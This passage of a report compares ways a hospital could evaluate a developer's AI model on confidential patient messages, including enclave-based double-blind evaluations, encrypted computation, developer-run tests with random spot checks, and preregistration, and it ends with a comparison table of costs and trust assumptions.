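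In a 2024 trial of the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Researchers have since tried the method on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a trial that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The evaluators were AVERI, an auditing research institute, which used unreleased safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

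Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia rather than a measurement from the trial. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that the overhead can still be substantial, especially when training models. For Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code.

The trial also required more trust in Google than the word "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The model also depended on proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it. A hospital could depend less on the developer by using another company's cloud, if the developer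 agreed to put its weights there.

A successful test would still not show that customers receive the same model. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the model's fingerprint with the test result and running the deployed service in an enclave that would not start unless the fingerprint matched. The developer could publish proof that a compressed model came from the full one, but the two may behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though the test settings also differed slightly. The hospital would also need the provider's filters and hidden instructions inside the enclave.

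Hospitals have another option when a developer will send them its model. Trask and colleagues describe MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI at the institutions that hold the data, so patient records never leave. A developer could send an encrypted model that runs only inside an enclave at the hospital.

### Computing on encrypted messages

Some cryptographic methods hide the messages without a special chip. With homomorphic encryption, the developer's computers calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted reply that only the hospital can open. Secure multi-party computation divides the work so that no participant sees the whole input. Both need the developer's cooperation, because an ordinary API does not support either method. Kim and Kang note that these methods usually cause long delays.

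Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the weights. They do not hide the messages from a developer who runs the test, because the computer that produces the proof has to process those messages. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

### Letting the developer run the test

The developer could also run the hospital's messages through the target model and return only the labels or the total. A contract would limit who may read the messages and require the developer to delete them afterwards. Isaac and colleagues say that such contracts, along with promises not to store prompts, have long kept outside tests confidential, but Trask and colleagues warn that accidental leaks are still possible. The hospital cannot use this option if the law forbids it to disclose the messages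 at all.

Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers let outsiders use non-public information, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's scope, timing and publication. The hospital should therefore settle the definition of harm, the model version and the reporting rules before the test starts.

The hospital can check more of the result if the developer returns a label for each reply instead of only a total. Suppose the developer reports that 50 of 5,000 replies were harmful. From this total alone, the hospital could not detect a lenient judge, the wrong model version or a counting mistake. With a label for each reply, it could check the judge by including some prewritten replies that its physicians had already labelled and comparing the two sets of labels.

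The hospital could check the other labels if the developer agreed to reveal a few replies. The developer would first send a digital fingerprint of every reply and its label, so that the hospital could detect later changes. The hospital would then choose 100 replies at random and have physicians grade them. If the developer had labelled 250 harmful replies as harmless, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of them. If it had mislabelled only 25, the chance would be about 40%, so the check could easily miss rare errors.

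The fingerprints would not show which model wrote the replies, though a zero-knowledge proof could in principle. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) also suggests sharing a fingerprint of a private benchmark so that developers can show that two models were tested on the same data. An enclave could provide similar evidence with much less computing.

Public forecasts make it harder for a developer to hide disappointing results. Because OpenAI had registered its main hypothesis about GPT-5.4, readers can see that the results did not support it. The company also disclosed that it had registered a previous misbehaviour rate as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, an error that favoured its own method. But outsiders cannot check the rates in real use, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

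After buying the product, the hospital would have the target model's drafts for its own patients. Physicians could label a random sample of these drafts and compare the result with the developer's figure. The contract could let the hospital cancel if the two differed by more than an agreed amount.

### Comparing the options

The table compares these methods with using a surrogate on the hospital's own servers.

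| Method | What it hides | Main cost | Whom or what the hospital must trust | Main doubt about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public messages | All patient messages, from everyone outside | Ordinary API fees | Nobody with patient data | Patients may ask different or harder questions |
| Encoded messages | Readable text, from the provider | Fine-tuning and 13–18% of the average test score | The secrecy of the code | The adapted target may behave differently |
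| Clean room | Messages from the developer, weights from the hospital | A neutral operator and legal agreements | The operator | Customers may receive a different model or filters |
| Hardware enclave | The same, and both from the computer's operator | Code review, plus computing overhead from under 5% to about 48 times the GPU price | The chip maker, cloud company and approved software | Customers may receive a different model or filters |
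| Encrypted computation | Messages from the developer | Very slow computing and the developer's cooperation | The cryptography and its software | The developer may have to simplify the model |
| Developer-run test | Messages from the public, but not from the developer | Negotiating and checking the contract | The developer | The labels or the model version may be wrong |
| Surrogate | All patient messages, from everyone outside | Local hardware | Nobody outside with patient data | The target may behave differently |
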